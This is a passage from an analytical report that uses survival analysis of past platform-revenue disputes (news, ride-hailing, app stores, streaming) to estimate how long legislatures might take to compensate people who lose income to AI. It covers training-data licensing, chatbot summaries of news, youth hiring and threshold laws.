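The other eight laws fail for different reasons. A large South Korean developer still keeps $7 of a $10 sale through Apple, as it did before the law, and Britain's regulator has not changed the commission. Chile's law did not measurably raise pay. Belgian performers are waiting for a court ruling, California's drivers for a first contract, and most European drivers for their national parliaments to act. In Australia, the first right drivers could enforce was to challenge their removal from an app. Google never paid under the German law.

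| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Finished cases | Median wait, years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Law passed | 15 | 14.2 | 5.2% |
| Dominant company's arrival | Law passed | 15 | 13.0 | 5.6% |
| First inquiry or bill | Law passed | 15 | 5.0 | 14.6% |
| Launch | Law that lasted | 14 | 15.3 | 4.6% |
| Launch | Money paid | 7 | 19.3 | 2.1% |
| First inquiry or bill | Money paid | 7 | more than 10 | 4.7% |

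The same twenty cases can therefore give a median of either five or nineteen years. The last row has no useful median, because the estimate of S(t) is still 0.64 ten years after the first inquiry and only one case finished later than that, the American songwriters', who were paid after almost fifteen years.

### How the cases were chosen

A more serious problem is that cases tend to become known because a law passed. All five open cases are in the US Congress or the British Parliament. All thirteen cases from other legislatures ended in a law, which is not a believable success rate for the world's parliaments. Reporters and scholars notice when Chile or South Korea passes a law on digital platforms. A parliament that does nothing attracts little notice abroad, unless English-speaking writers follow it every week.

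The table leaves out many countries where these companies operate. Apple opened its store in dozens of countries, but the table covers only five jurisdictions for it. *Spreading the sharing economy* (Kim and Suh, 2021) found that Uber had launched in 85 countries by 2017, but the table covers drivers only in the EU, three other countries and two American states.

Adding to the table twenty hypothetical countries where an intermediary arrived 14 years ago and parliament has done nothing would halve the yearly rate, from 5.2 per cent to 2.6, and cut the share of claimants with a law within 14 years from 45 per cent to about 22. A proper count would require listing every country where each company operates, then looking for laws in each. For now, the medians above are best read as the wait in places where the issue was already getting attention.

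A milder bias comes from where companies launch, because the lag can't start until they do. Kim and Suh also found that Uber launched sooner in countries with a stronger rule of law and better regulation of markets. So companies pick countries whose governments work fairly well, which may also be the ones that can write and enforce a law on pay.

The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies probabilities together because it treats each event as independent of the others, but these laws were not independent. The European publishers' right and the Belgian performers' law both come from one EU directive, passed in April 2019. Canada based its arbitration on Australia's. Germany's failed law came before the EU's version, and German publishers are counted twice, once on their own and once among Europe's. Britain, Japan and the EU were studying the same two app store companies at the same time.

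Copying also occurs outside the table. ProMarket's *The Future of the Online Platform Regulation Act in South Korea* (2025) attributes the country's broader platform bill partly to complaints about "excessive commission fees" and names the EU as the pioneer of such laws. The bill has not passed, but if it did, it would count more as another law derived from the EU's than as independent evidence.

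If the twenty cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median launch-to-law lag would be about 11 to 17 years. Some of the cases are near-copies of others, so there are fewer independent cases, perhaps ten or twelve, and the correct interval is wider.

### Three cases left out

Three well-known disputes are not in the table, and they don't all push the same way.

The shortest lag was in capping the commissions that apps such as DoorDash charge restaurants, which could reach 30 per cent of an order. San Francisco's stay-at-home order took effect on 17 March 2020. The city capped the commission at 15 per cent by emergency order 24 days later, on 10 April, and made the cap permanent in June 2021, according to the NYC Food Policy Center. Li and Wang (2024), in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, counted 68 American cities and states with similar caps by March 2021.

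These governments had already begun considering action on delivery apps. Bloomberg Government's *San Francisco Caps Restaurant Delivery Fees at 15%* reports that one of the city's supervisors had already planned a cap. Dawson's (2019) *In NYC delivery hearing, Grubhub execs get grilled* reports that New York's council held a hearing on the apps in June 2019, which participants called the first of its kind. According to the think tank ITIF (2020), New York was considering a 10 per cent cap before the lockdown. It enacted a cap in May 2020, so its inquiry-to-law lag was 11 months. Its launch-to-law lag was about seven years if counted from DoorDash's founding in 2013.

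The effect of these caps on the base rate depends on how they are counted. Counting them as seventy separate cases of seven years each would cut the table's median launch-to-law lag from 14.2 years to seven, while counting them as one case would leave it at 14.2. Treating them as one case is more accurate because one pandemic set off nearly all of them. Anyone counting cities separately would also have to count the thousands of American cities that never passed a cap.

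Few of the caps lasted. Sullivan (2024), in *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, notes that the first ones were temporary and that only a few cities, including San Francisco, New York and Minneapolis, made theirs permanent. The apps sued San Francisco and New York. New York was the only place that still had a cap when its council voted to loosen it in 2025, according to Restaurant Business' *New York City Council votes to lift cap on delivery fees*. Before the vote, an app could take up to 23 per cent, or $6.90 of a $30 order. Restaurants can now buy extra promotion, which raises the limit to 43 per cent, or $12.90. That is more than the $9 a restaurant typically paid on such an order before there was any cap.

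New York City's companion law of 2021 required food delivery apps to share customers' names and contact details with restaurants. A federal appeals court ruled the law unconstitutional in August 2026 (Reuters, *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional*, 2026).

It is also uncertain whether restaurants gained. Under a 15 per cent cap, a restaurant keeps $25.50 of a $30 order instead of $21, so it could lose almost 18 per cent of its app orders before its income from them fell. Li and Wang compared restaurants in 14 places that adopted caps in 2020 with similar restaurants elsewhere. Independent restaurants, which the caps were meant to help, lost orders and revenue on the apps, while chains gained. The apps became less likely to recommend independents and more likely to recommend chains, which still paid the full rate.

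Sullivan's results were more favourable to restaurants. The apps raised customers' fees by 7 to 20 per cent and lost 7 per cent of their sales, but extra orders placed directly with restaurants made up for most of that loss. Restaurants pay no commission on direct orders, so their profits rise in the study's model, largely at customers' expense. The two studies' results differ partly because Li and Wang looked at sales through the apps, while Sullivan also counted direct orders.

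Restaurants that were overcharged waited much longer for their money. New York first acted against an app for breaking the cap in April 2026, nearly six years after the first cap. HungryPanda, an app popular with Asian immigrants, agreed to repay more than $580,000 to over 380 restaurants, or roughly $1,500 each, according to *Mamdani Administration Acts to Protect Immigrant Restaurant Owners* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

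New York's couriers did better than its restaurants. Their minimum pay before tips has been at least $21.44 an hour since April 2025, compared with $5.39 two years earlier, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Including more local laws would probably add some short lags and some substantial financial gains, along with a great many open cases.

The second omission has the opposite effect. Amazon opened its American marketplace to outside sellers in 2000. It earned $172 billion worldwide from services to such sellers in 2025, and fees can take about half of what a seller receives on a typical sale, according to Modern Retail (2026). The rest has to cover the goods and all other costs. Part of the fees pays for storage and delivery, which a seller would have to buy somewhere anyway. Amazon describes those services as optional, but most sellers say they can't succeed without them.

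The United States has responded with lawsuits instead of a statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023. The American Prospect's *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (2026) reports that sellers were complaining three years later that the fees had got worse, and that some prominent ones held a one-day boycott. The FTC sued again in September 2026, this time over Amazon's advertising auctions, according to *Amazon's Monopoly Is Growing and so Are Its Harms* (2026), a statement from ILSR, which campaigns against the company. With no statute yet, American sellers would be an open case of about 26 years, the longest of all. Indonesia recently adopted rules that increase oversight of marketplace fees, according to MLex's *Indonesia broadens digital marketplace oversight with new platform regulations*, though more oversight does not necessarily lower fees.

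Video creators are a less certain case. YouTube chose to pay them 55 per cent of the revenue from advertisements shown on their videos. In August 2026 it announced its first significant changes to the programme since 2018, which affect more than 3 million creators. In January 2026 Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed a "Creator Bill of Rights" that asks for clear revenue-sharing terms, among other things, according to Tubefilter's *In Congress, Ro Khanna proposes a “Creator Bill of Rights”* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ro Khanna's *Creators Bill of Rights* is a resolution expressing the opinion of the House, so it would not bind YouTube even if the House passed it.

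YouTube creators may not belong in the table. Unlike newspapers and taxi drivers, most of them had no income from this work before the intermediary arrived, and they have never been better paid, so it is hard to say they lost something. If their 55 per cent share is nevertheless too low, the harm is still uncorrected after about 19 years.

Adding all three disputes as one case each raises the median launch-to-law lag only from 14.2 years to 15, and lowers the yearly rate from 5.2 per cent to 4.7. The median is fairly steady when a few cases are added or removed, but it changes much more when the lag is measured from a different starting point or to a different end point.

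### Do some claimants wait longer than others?

Olson's theory implies that scattered claimants, such as drivers and songwriters, should wait longer than a few large publishers. The table below gives each group's yearly rate on the two clocks, counting performers and songwriters as one group.

| Claimants | Cases | Laws | Yearly rate since launch | Yearly rate since first inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
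| Drivers | 6 | 5 | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Publishers | 5 | 4 | 5.5% | 22.1% |
| App developers | 5 | 4 | 5.2% | 17.3% |
| Songwriters and performers | 4 | 2 | 2.7% | 6.8% |

Songwriters and performers waited longest for a correction, whether counting from the launch or from when officials took up their complaint, as the theory predicts. But drivers are just as scattered, and they had the shortest wait counting from the launch. Publishers had the shortest wait once officials had taken up their complaint, but they waited longer than drivers for that to happen. Olson's argument about organising would suggest the reverse, though the comparison is rough because the launch date for news is vague.

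The drivers' lead looks impressive in a standard statistical test. If all four groups had the same chance of getting a law at each point, drivers would have got about two of the fifteen laws, but they got five. Under that assumption, the probability of a gap at least that large is about 2 per cent by the logrank test, which Clark and colleagues recommend for comparing two survival curves.

That result is weaker than it sounds. With four groups to choose from, the chance that one of them would stand out this much is nearer 7 per cent. More importantly, Uber arrived between 2010 and 2014, later than the other three models in most places. When the burst of laws began in 2018, drivers had waited about seven years and American songwriters almost seventeen. Drivers may have got laws faster only because of when they complained. If the wait is counted from the first inquiry, which removes most of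 this difference, drivers got laws at almost the same rate as the other groups.

The lag may depend more on the legislature than on the claimants. The EU's three lags from inquiry to law are within six months of one another, which suggests that the Commission's procedure determines their length. In Britain, developers waited 5.7 years, performers have waited more than six, and drivers more than ten. Congress has passed a law in one of four cases. But failures are also best recorded in the British and American cases.

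Twenty cases cannot separate these explanations. Each group of claimants faced a different kind of company, with a different revenue model and launch date, so a difference between drivers and publishers could come from any of these. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events for each cause under study, and there are only fifteen laws here, some of them copies. Even a much larger sample can be inadequate. Kim and Suh had 142 countries and 77 launches, but their two main explanations, the rule of law and the quality of regulation, were so closely correlated (0.93) that they had to test them separately.

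Even a small sample can count against a theory's firm prediction. Five of the six groups of drivers have a law, so being numerous and scattered does not by itself keep claimants waiting for decades. The American publishers still have no law after at least 18 years, despite their old trade associations and friends in Congress, so a small, well-connected group can also fail to get one.

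## Does AI resemble these cases?

The twenty waits are a guide to AI only if AI companies affect other people's incomes in roughly the way that Spotify, Apple, Uber and Google do. Three groups already have a complaint. Authors, artists and publishers want payment for the works that companies used to train their models. News publishers say people who read an AI-written answer no longer visit the site it came from. Employers may have less reason to hire young people looking for a first office job.

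An AI search service fits the definition of a digital intermediary almost exactly, since it stands between a newspaper and its readers and affects how many of them reach the newspaper. A company that trains a model on a novel fits it more loosely, because the novelist never accepted the company's terms and may not know that it has the book. An office worker supplies nothing to the AI company. The employer buys the software and decides whom to hire, so legislators who wanted to help the worker would first have to choose whether the employer or the AI company should pay.

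### Payment for training

Developers train a language model by copying a vast collection of text and adjusting the model until it predicts that text well. The copying makes copyright law relevant. But nobody can readily measure how much one book contributed to the finished model, so there is no equivalent of the play counts Spotify uses to divide royalties. A law on payment therefore needs to set both a price and a rule for dividing the money.

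In the United States, compensation has come from a court case. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. In September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, a little over $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, before legal fees.

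Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, because the damages rule that helped the songwriters could in theory have cost it $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 a book. The settlement is a remedy won in court, not a correction, and it covers only the past. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys and scans one copy of each book owes the authors nothing more. At $20 a copy, the same 480,000 books would cost $9.6 million, less than 1 per cent of the settlement. Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, wrote two days after Alsup that training without permission would often be unlawful because the models' output competes with the originals.

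Congress has left judges to decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023 and reported in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some is not. It advised the government to let a market in licences develop before intervening. In July 2025, two senators introduced a bill to let people sue companies that train on their work without consent, but Congress has not passed it.

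India has the most complete proposal. In December 2025 a committee led by the industry department proposed a mandatory blanket licence, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, in return for statutory royalties. The American licence for songs works on the same principle. But the committee promised a second paper by February 2026 and had not prepared it in October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

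Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court weakened the claimants' position. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused a request by ANI, a news agency, to stop OpenAI from using its articles for training. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision on whether such training infringes copyright. Bansal held provisionally that the training counts as fair dealing, and added that nobody could afford to develop a model if training required licences from many sources. That is a good argument against thousands of separate licences, but hardly against the committee's single licence, which is meant to avoid them. The ruling may matter more for its effect on bargaining. The threat of damages led American streaming services to accept a blanket licence, and OpenAI now faces less of that threat in India.

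Brazil has come closest to passing a law. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced a general AI bill in May 2023, the Senate approved it in December 2024, and it has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since then. The bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). In June 2026 the Chamber's president said the text was not ready and needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July leaders put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

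The columnist Matheus Leitão blames the AI bill's delay on a group of deputies aligned with the technology companies. He writes that they plan to delay the bill as long as possible, then strip it of substance and leave subjects such as copyright to later regulation (Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*). This resembles the stalling that Mazur and Serafin described in Poland. The same deputies oppose a separate bill on competition between platforms, which the Chamber took off its agenda in mid-November and had not voted on by 1 December (Mann (2026), in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*). The AI bill's delay also has ordinary causes, including an election and a disagreement between the two chambers.

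The British government at first sided with AI developers, proposing in December 2024 to let them train on any copyright work unless the owner opted out. Artists protested, and on 18 March 2026 ministers announced that this was no longer their preferred option, but they have not chosen another. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture, had to write to a minister to ask who was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). A petition for a legal duty to disclose training data (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*) passed 10,000 signatures, a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied that it would look at best practice.

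European Union law already allows much of the copying. The 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, although owners can opt out. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar said that this exception generally covers the training of language models. He was advising the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), its first case on generative AI. He recommended that the court not rule on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the claimant's articles.

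Getty Images had a similar difficulty in Britain. During the trial, it dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the country. It lost most of its other claims in the High Court and has gone to the Court of Appeal, but the appeal will leave some of the main questions open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Uber needs cars in London to serve Londoners, but a developer can train a model for British customers anywhere.

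| Jurisdiction | First official step on training | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate bill, May 2023 | Senate approved it in 2024; lower house has not voted |
| United States | Copyright Office inquiry, August 2023 | No statute; $1.5 billion settlement in one case |
| United Kingdom | Consultation, December 2024 | Opt-out no longer preferred; nothing in its place |
| India | Government committee, 2025 | Blanket licence proposed; second paper overdue |
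| European Union | Draft report in a parliamentary committee, mid-2025 | Adviser thinks training generally lawful; judgment to come |

### Answers that replace visits

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can search the web, retrieve articles and write an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out publishers' two complaints, that companies take their articles without permission or payment and that the summaries may then replace the articles.

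The second complaint is that AI answers reduce the visits that Google used to describe as publishers' compensation. At Silva's figure of 6.3 Australian cents a visit, a newspaper that received 2 million visits a month from Google gained A$126,000. If AI answers replaced a third of those visits, the newspaper would lose A$42,000 a month, even though its articles were as useful to Google as before. These numbers are only illustrative, since there is no agreement on how many visits AI answers replace.

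The European Commission took the first official step in December 2025, when it opened a competition inquiry into Google's use of publishers' material for AI answers. The *Like Company* case could produce a remedy sooner, because it concerns the publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, and the judges can decide whether that right covers chatbots without a new law.

Szpunar thinks it sometimes does. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he bases the answer on whether the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, and on whether it repeats the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) treats these as separate ways of breaking the law. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such copying is inherent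 in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Anyone may still use the facts in an article. Suppose a reporter learns that a town will close its library in March to repair the roof. A chatbot that reproduces most of the story may infringe the newspaper's right, but one that gives the date and the reason in a plain sentence probably does not, and the reader has even less reason to click. Google could therefore avoid much of the cost by paraphrasing more thoroughly, as Meta avoided Canada's law by dropping news.

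The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel has a different objection. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The record supports Schrepel, since a legal right did not get publishers paid in Germany, and publishers in France needed the competition authority as well.

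Australia's new levy exempts search services that rely mainly on large language models. The exemption did not matter much while nearly everyone used ordinary search engines. But if readers and advertisers move to chatbots, the platform revenue subject to the levy will shrink, and Parliament may need a third law.

### Wages and hiring

Three studies from 2026 disagree about whether AI is costing young people jobs:

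- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of the young had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total headcount.
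- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The case that AI has reduced hiring of young workers depends largely on what happened in jobs that AI barely affects. Suppose employers used to hire 100 young programmers and 100 young electricians a year, and now hire only 70 programmers. If they still hire 100 electricians, AI is a likely cause of the fall. If they hire 75, most of the fall probably has some other cause, such as high interest rates. The effect may also differ between countries, so all three studies could be right.

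A legislature that wants to compensate these people has to decide who qualifies, how much they get and who pays. If a country has a million young people in exposed occupations and the American gap is entirely due to AI, it might owe support to 190,000 of them. At $5,000 each, that would cost $950 million a year. If the Canadian result is closer to the truth, it owes almost nothing. Companies that would have to pay can cite the lower figure, and legislators who are in no hurry can ask for another study, as British ministers did with music streaming.

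Disagreement about a harm does not always stop a law. Newspapers have obtained laws in several countries even though economists still argue over whether search engines harm them at all. But newspapers knew that they were the ones who might be harmed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, with AI as one possible cause. The gap comes from people never being hired, not from layoffs. People a company did not hire have no union there and usually cannot find out whether AI was the reason. In Olson's terms, they are less able to organize than drivers, who can at least meet at the airport.

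As an early step, a November 2025 Senate bill would make large companies report how many people they had laid off, retrained or decided not to hire because of AI. That would help officials see AI's effect on jobs sooner, but it would not compensate workers. An employer's stated reason for not filling a job is also hard to check.

### The quick laws are about something else

Legislatures have moved much faster on safety and transparency. The table measures time from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The details of the state laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

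| Law | Enacted | Years since ChatGPT | Main duties on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 1.5 | Rules that depend on the risk of the system; some high-risk duties start only in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 2.8 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 3.1 | From January 2027, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
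| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 3.6 | From 2027, similar duties; annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws look quick, since the shortest lag from launch to law among the twenty waits was seven years. But the EU's lag is short because the Commission began work before ChatGPT existed, publishing a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposing the Act in 2021. Counted from the white paper, the Act took 4.3 years, longer than any of the EU's three corrections took from first inquiry to law.

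The EU has also postponed part of the Act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to December 2027, and moved the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Act's bans on a few uses of AI already apply, but the postponed duties are now due to start 3.5 and 4.1 years after enactment. No correction in the four cases took more than 2.2 years to have its first effect.

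None of these laws moves income from AI companies to the people who say they have lost it. They require developers to write documents, report accidents and, in Illinois, pay auditors. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, and a company that complies pays nothing. A levy at Australia's rate of 2.75 per cent, if it applied to all of that developer's revenue, would cost $13.75 million every year regardless of its conduct. The leading developers had also published safety frameworks before any state required them, and Anthropic endorsed the Californian law. Companies have much less reason to fight these laws than a levy, so the speed at which the laws passed is weak evidence of how long a distributional correction would take.

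The nearest thing to an exception is the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. This brings publishers no money, but it might help the next one in Like Company's position, which would otherwise have no evidence that a model was trained on its articles.

### Would the wait be shorter or longer?

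There is good reason to expect AI claimants to get laws sooner than songwriters did, because AI is in the news every day, whereas few voters in 2006 had heard of a mechanical licence. But most of the laws this attention has produced so far concern safety rather than distributional harms, and a legislature that has just passed a large AI act may feel that it has dealt with the subject.

Legislators can also copy existing laws. India's committee proposed the kind of licence that Congress first created in 1909, and Europe's judges may extend a publishers' right that is already seven years old. Taxes can spread in the same way. According to Leitão, António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3 per cent levy on the digital revenue of large platforms on 21 November 2026, and a Brazilian senator has proposed one at the same rate. Neither is specifically a tax on AI, but a parliament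 that had one could extend it to AI companies more easily than it could write a new law. The app-store cases suggest caution, since a template helped governments draft bills more than it helped parliaments pass them.

Publishers, the best-organised claimants in the four cases, are making claims again over AI, but their interests are less united this time. OpenAI has signed licences with Axel Springer and News Corp, and a publisher that already has a contract gains less from a law. Facebook's deals in Australia left out SBS and The Conversation, and AI companies' deals could also leave some publishers out. If the largest publishers settle privately, freelance writers and small websites may have to campaign alone.

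Most of the losers, however, are scattered. Dinenage asked in the Commons what the government was doing to help smaller and independent creators sell licences collectively. An illustrator who loses a few commissions a year has about as little reason to lobby as one of Olson's songwriters, and has less evidence to show a legislator, because no royalty statement records work lost to AI.

Countries also compete more over AI than they did over taxis or music. Justice Bansal cited harm to models being developed in India as one reason for refusing the order that ANI wanted. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that at a hearing in Brazil in August, Sérgio Branco, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, supported openness about training data but warned against rules that would discourage developers in the country.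 Legislatures are also under pressure from Washington unlike any that Germany's parliament faced in 2013. Leitão reports that twenty Republican members of Congress asked the White House to make Brazil's competition bill a priority in trade talks, and that President Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that tax American digital services.

The risk that developers will move abroad depends on how a law is designed. A charge for training models in a country gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, but a company cannot avoid a charge on AI services sold to the country's residents by building its model abroad. OpenAI would be in the same position as Uber, which could not escape London's rules by relocating while still serving Londoners. The country would still risk tariffs, or a company withdrawing its product, as Meta did with news.

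Finally, the technology may change while a bill is in parliament. This pacing problem explained little about app stores, but it fits AI better. When Pacheco introduced the Brazilian bill, the debate was mainly about training. By November 2026, the more immediate question in Europe was about chatbots that fetch articles after training. A law that covered only training data would miss this. A royalty on everything an AI company earns would still apply after such changes, but it would be harder to justify as payment for any particular author's work.

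The arguments for a short wait apply mainly to publishers, while the arguments for a long wait apply mainly to workers and freelancers. A single estimate for AI as a whole would hide this difference.

### Laws that wait for a threshold

A legislature unsure of the harm can pass a law now that takes effect only when some measured quantity crosses a set level. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany recommends laws of this kind for AI. In one of his examples, mounting job losses would trigger extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If jobs grew instead, the same legislation would improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies. He also proposes sliding scales, such as tax rates that rise as incomes become more unequal.

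Skladany expects that help would arrive before the problem became hard to reverse, that politicians would have to think through several futures instead of guessing at one, and that companies would know the rules in advance. While nobody knows how large the losses will be, a tax that might never apply would probably also be easier to pass than one that starts soon. This advantage shrinks if companies are fairly sure that the threshold will be reached.

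Liu suggests possible thresholds for a warehouse, describing the numbers as untested illustrations. A review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. It would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. The response could include advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the company, and a quicker competition review. Employers could finance separate funds for high-exposure industries to pay for wage insurance.

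Suppose that robot hours at one warehouse rise by 25 per cent, from 10,000 to 12,500, and workers' hours spent carrying goods fall by 12.5 per cent, from 40,000 to 35,000. The review starts. But if the manager relabels 1,500 hours of packing as carrying, the recorded fall is only to 36,500, or under 9 per cent, and the review doesn't start. To counter such gaming, Liu proposes records that auditors can check, verification by outsiders and regular revision of the thresholds. All of these add to the cost, which he would limit by asking less of small deployments.

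A threshold can also give a false signal, because workers' hours fall in a recession whether or not the company has bought robots. Requiring proof that AI was the cause would avoid this mistake, but officials would then have to settle the question on which the American, French and Canadian researchers disagree.

The United States has used a threshold of this kind since 1970. A state's unemployed workers qualify for extra weeks of benefits when the state's rate of claims is both high and rising. Under the basic test, at least 5 per cent of insured workers must be claiming, and the rate must be at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. A state stuck at 6 per cent for three years meets the first condition but fails the second, so its workers lose the extra weeks even though the rate has not fallen. When this threatened to happen after the 2008 financial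 crisis, Congress let states compare their rates with three earlier years instead of two. Congress has also passed separate emergency programmes in recent recessions, so the automatic rule has not removed the need for new laws.

A threshold law would have a short launch-to-law lag and a law-to-effect lag of unknown length. Its supporters would have to pass it, then defend it when it started to cost somebody money. Skladany points out that legislators could always amend such laws, which makes them flexible but undermines the stability he promises to companies. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties six days before they were due to start, and a legislature could likewise postpone a tax on the day its threshold was reached.

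## From past lags to a forecast for AI

A forecast is useful only if people can agree afterwards whether it came true. Forecasters could ask, for example, whether the United States Congress will enact, by 31 December 2030, a statute that requires companies developing generative AI models to pay authors for using their works in training. This question specifies a legislature, a group of claimants, a duty and a deadline, whereas "Will governments share out the gains from AI?" is too vague to settle. A forecaster can change any of the four details and still have a question that can be settled.

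The question's wording should also settle doubtful cases in advance. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a question about AI laws before 2026, excluded executive orders, new agency rules under existing laws, research funding and committees set up to study AI. A question about payment should also exclude court settlements like Anthropic's and laws that only let authors refuse or sue, like the American bill of July 2025. It should count a compulsory licence like the one India's committee proposed.

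We measure the wait from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the claimants have waited four years. That start date fits authors better than news publishers, whose complaint about AI answers became serious only when Google put those answers above ordinary search results in 2024.

### The calculation

The twenty waits give S(t), the probability that claimants still have no law t years after the launch. For a group that has already waited four years, the chance of a law by year T is:

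P(law by T, given none by 4 years) = 1 − S(T) ÷ S(4)

Dividing by S(4) leaves out any case that ended within four years, because AI's claimants have already waited longer than that. None of the twenty cases did, so S(4) is 1 and the division will only affect later forecasts. For example, if authors still have no law at the end of 2032, when S is 0.85, their chance of getting one by the end of 2035 will be 1 − 0.55 ÷ 0.85, or 35 per cent.

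The last column of the table instead uses the constant rate of 5.2 per cent a year over the remaining two, four and nine years.

| Law by the end of | Years since ChatGPT | S(T) | Chance from the pooled table | Chance at 5.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6.1 | 1.00 | 0% | 10% |
| 2030 | 8.1 | 0.90 | 10% | 19% |
| 2035 | 13.1 | 0.55 | 45% | 38% |

The constant rate gives a higher chance of a law in the next few years and a lower chance in the long run, because it spreads past laws evenly over time even though most of them came after the ninth year.

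The zero for 2028 is unreliable. If the true chance of a law within six years were 14 per cent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such law in twenty independent cases. Germany may also have passed its law sooner than assumed in the table. If the news model reached Germany at the end of 2008, German publishers waited a little over four years, and the figure for 2028 becomes 5 per cent.

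The 45 per cent estimate for 2035 is also fragile. The table lists the EU publishers' law at 13.0 years, the middle of a six-year range, and a slightly longer lag would cut the estimate to 40 per cent. Neither method accounts for the clustering of the laws in time. At the rate of 18 per cent a year seen from October 2018 to October 2024, the chance of a law by the end of 2030 would be 55 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at the earlier rate of 0.5 per cent a year.

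### One legislature or any legislature

These figures are for one legislature at a time. The chance that at least one of several legislatures acts is higher, but how much higher depends on whether they act independently.

Suppose that Brazil, India, Britain, the EU and the United States each have a 20 per cent chance of passing a payment law by the end of 2030. If the five outcomes were independent, the chance that none of them passed a law would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one law would be 67 per cent. If either all five passed a law or none did, the chance of at least one would be 20 per cent.

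The record suggests that the five legislatures' chances of acting are partly correlated. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the next four years resemble the busy period, with each legislature having an 18 per cent chance of acting each year, and a two-in-three chance that they resemble the quiet one, with a 0.5 per cent chance. Each legislature's chance of acting within the four years is still about 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five acts is 98 per cent in a busy period and 10 per cent in a quiet one, which gives a weighted average of 39 per cent. Treating the countries as independent would raise that figure by almost 30 points.

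The four earlier revenue models offer a rough check on this forecast. The first laws in the table came after about 7 years for news, 9.3 for drivers' pay, 13.1 for app stores and 16.9 for streaming. Only news had a law in the table by the age AI will reach at the end of 2030. One in four is probably too low an estimate, since the table may have missed some early laws, but it is far below 67 per cent.

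### Adjusting the starting number

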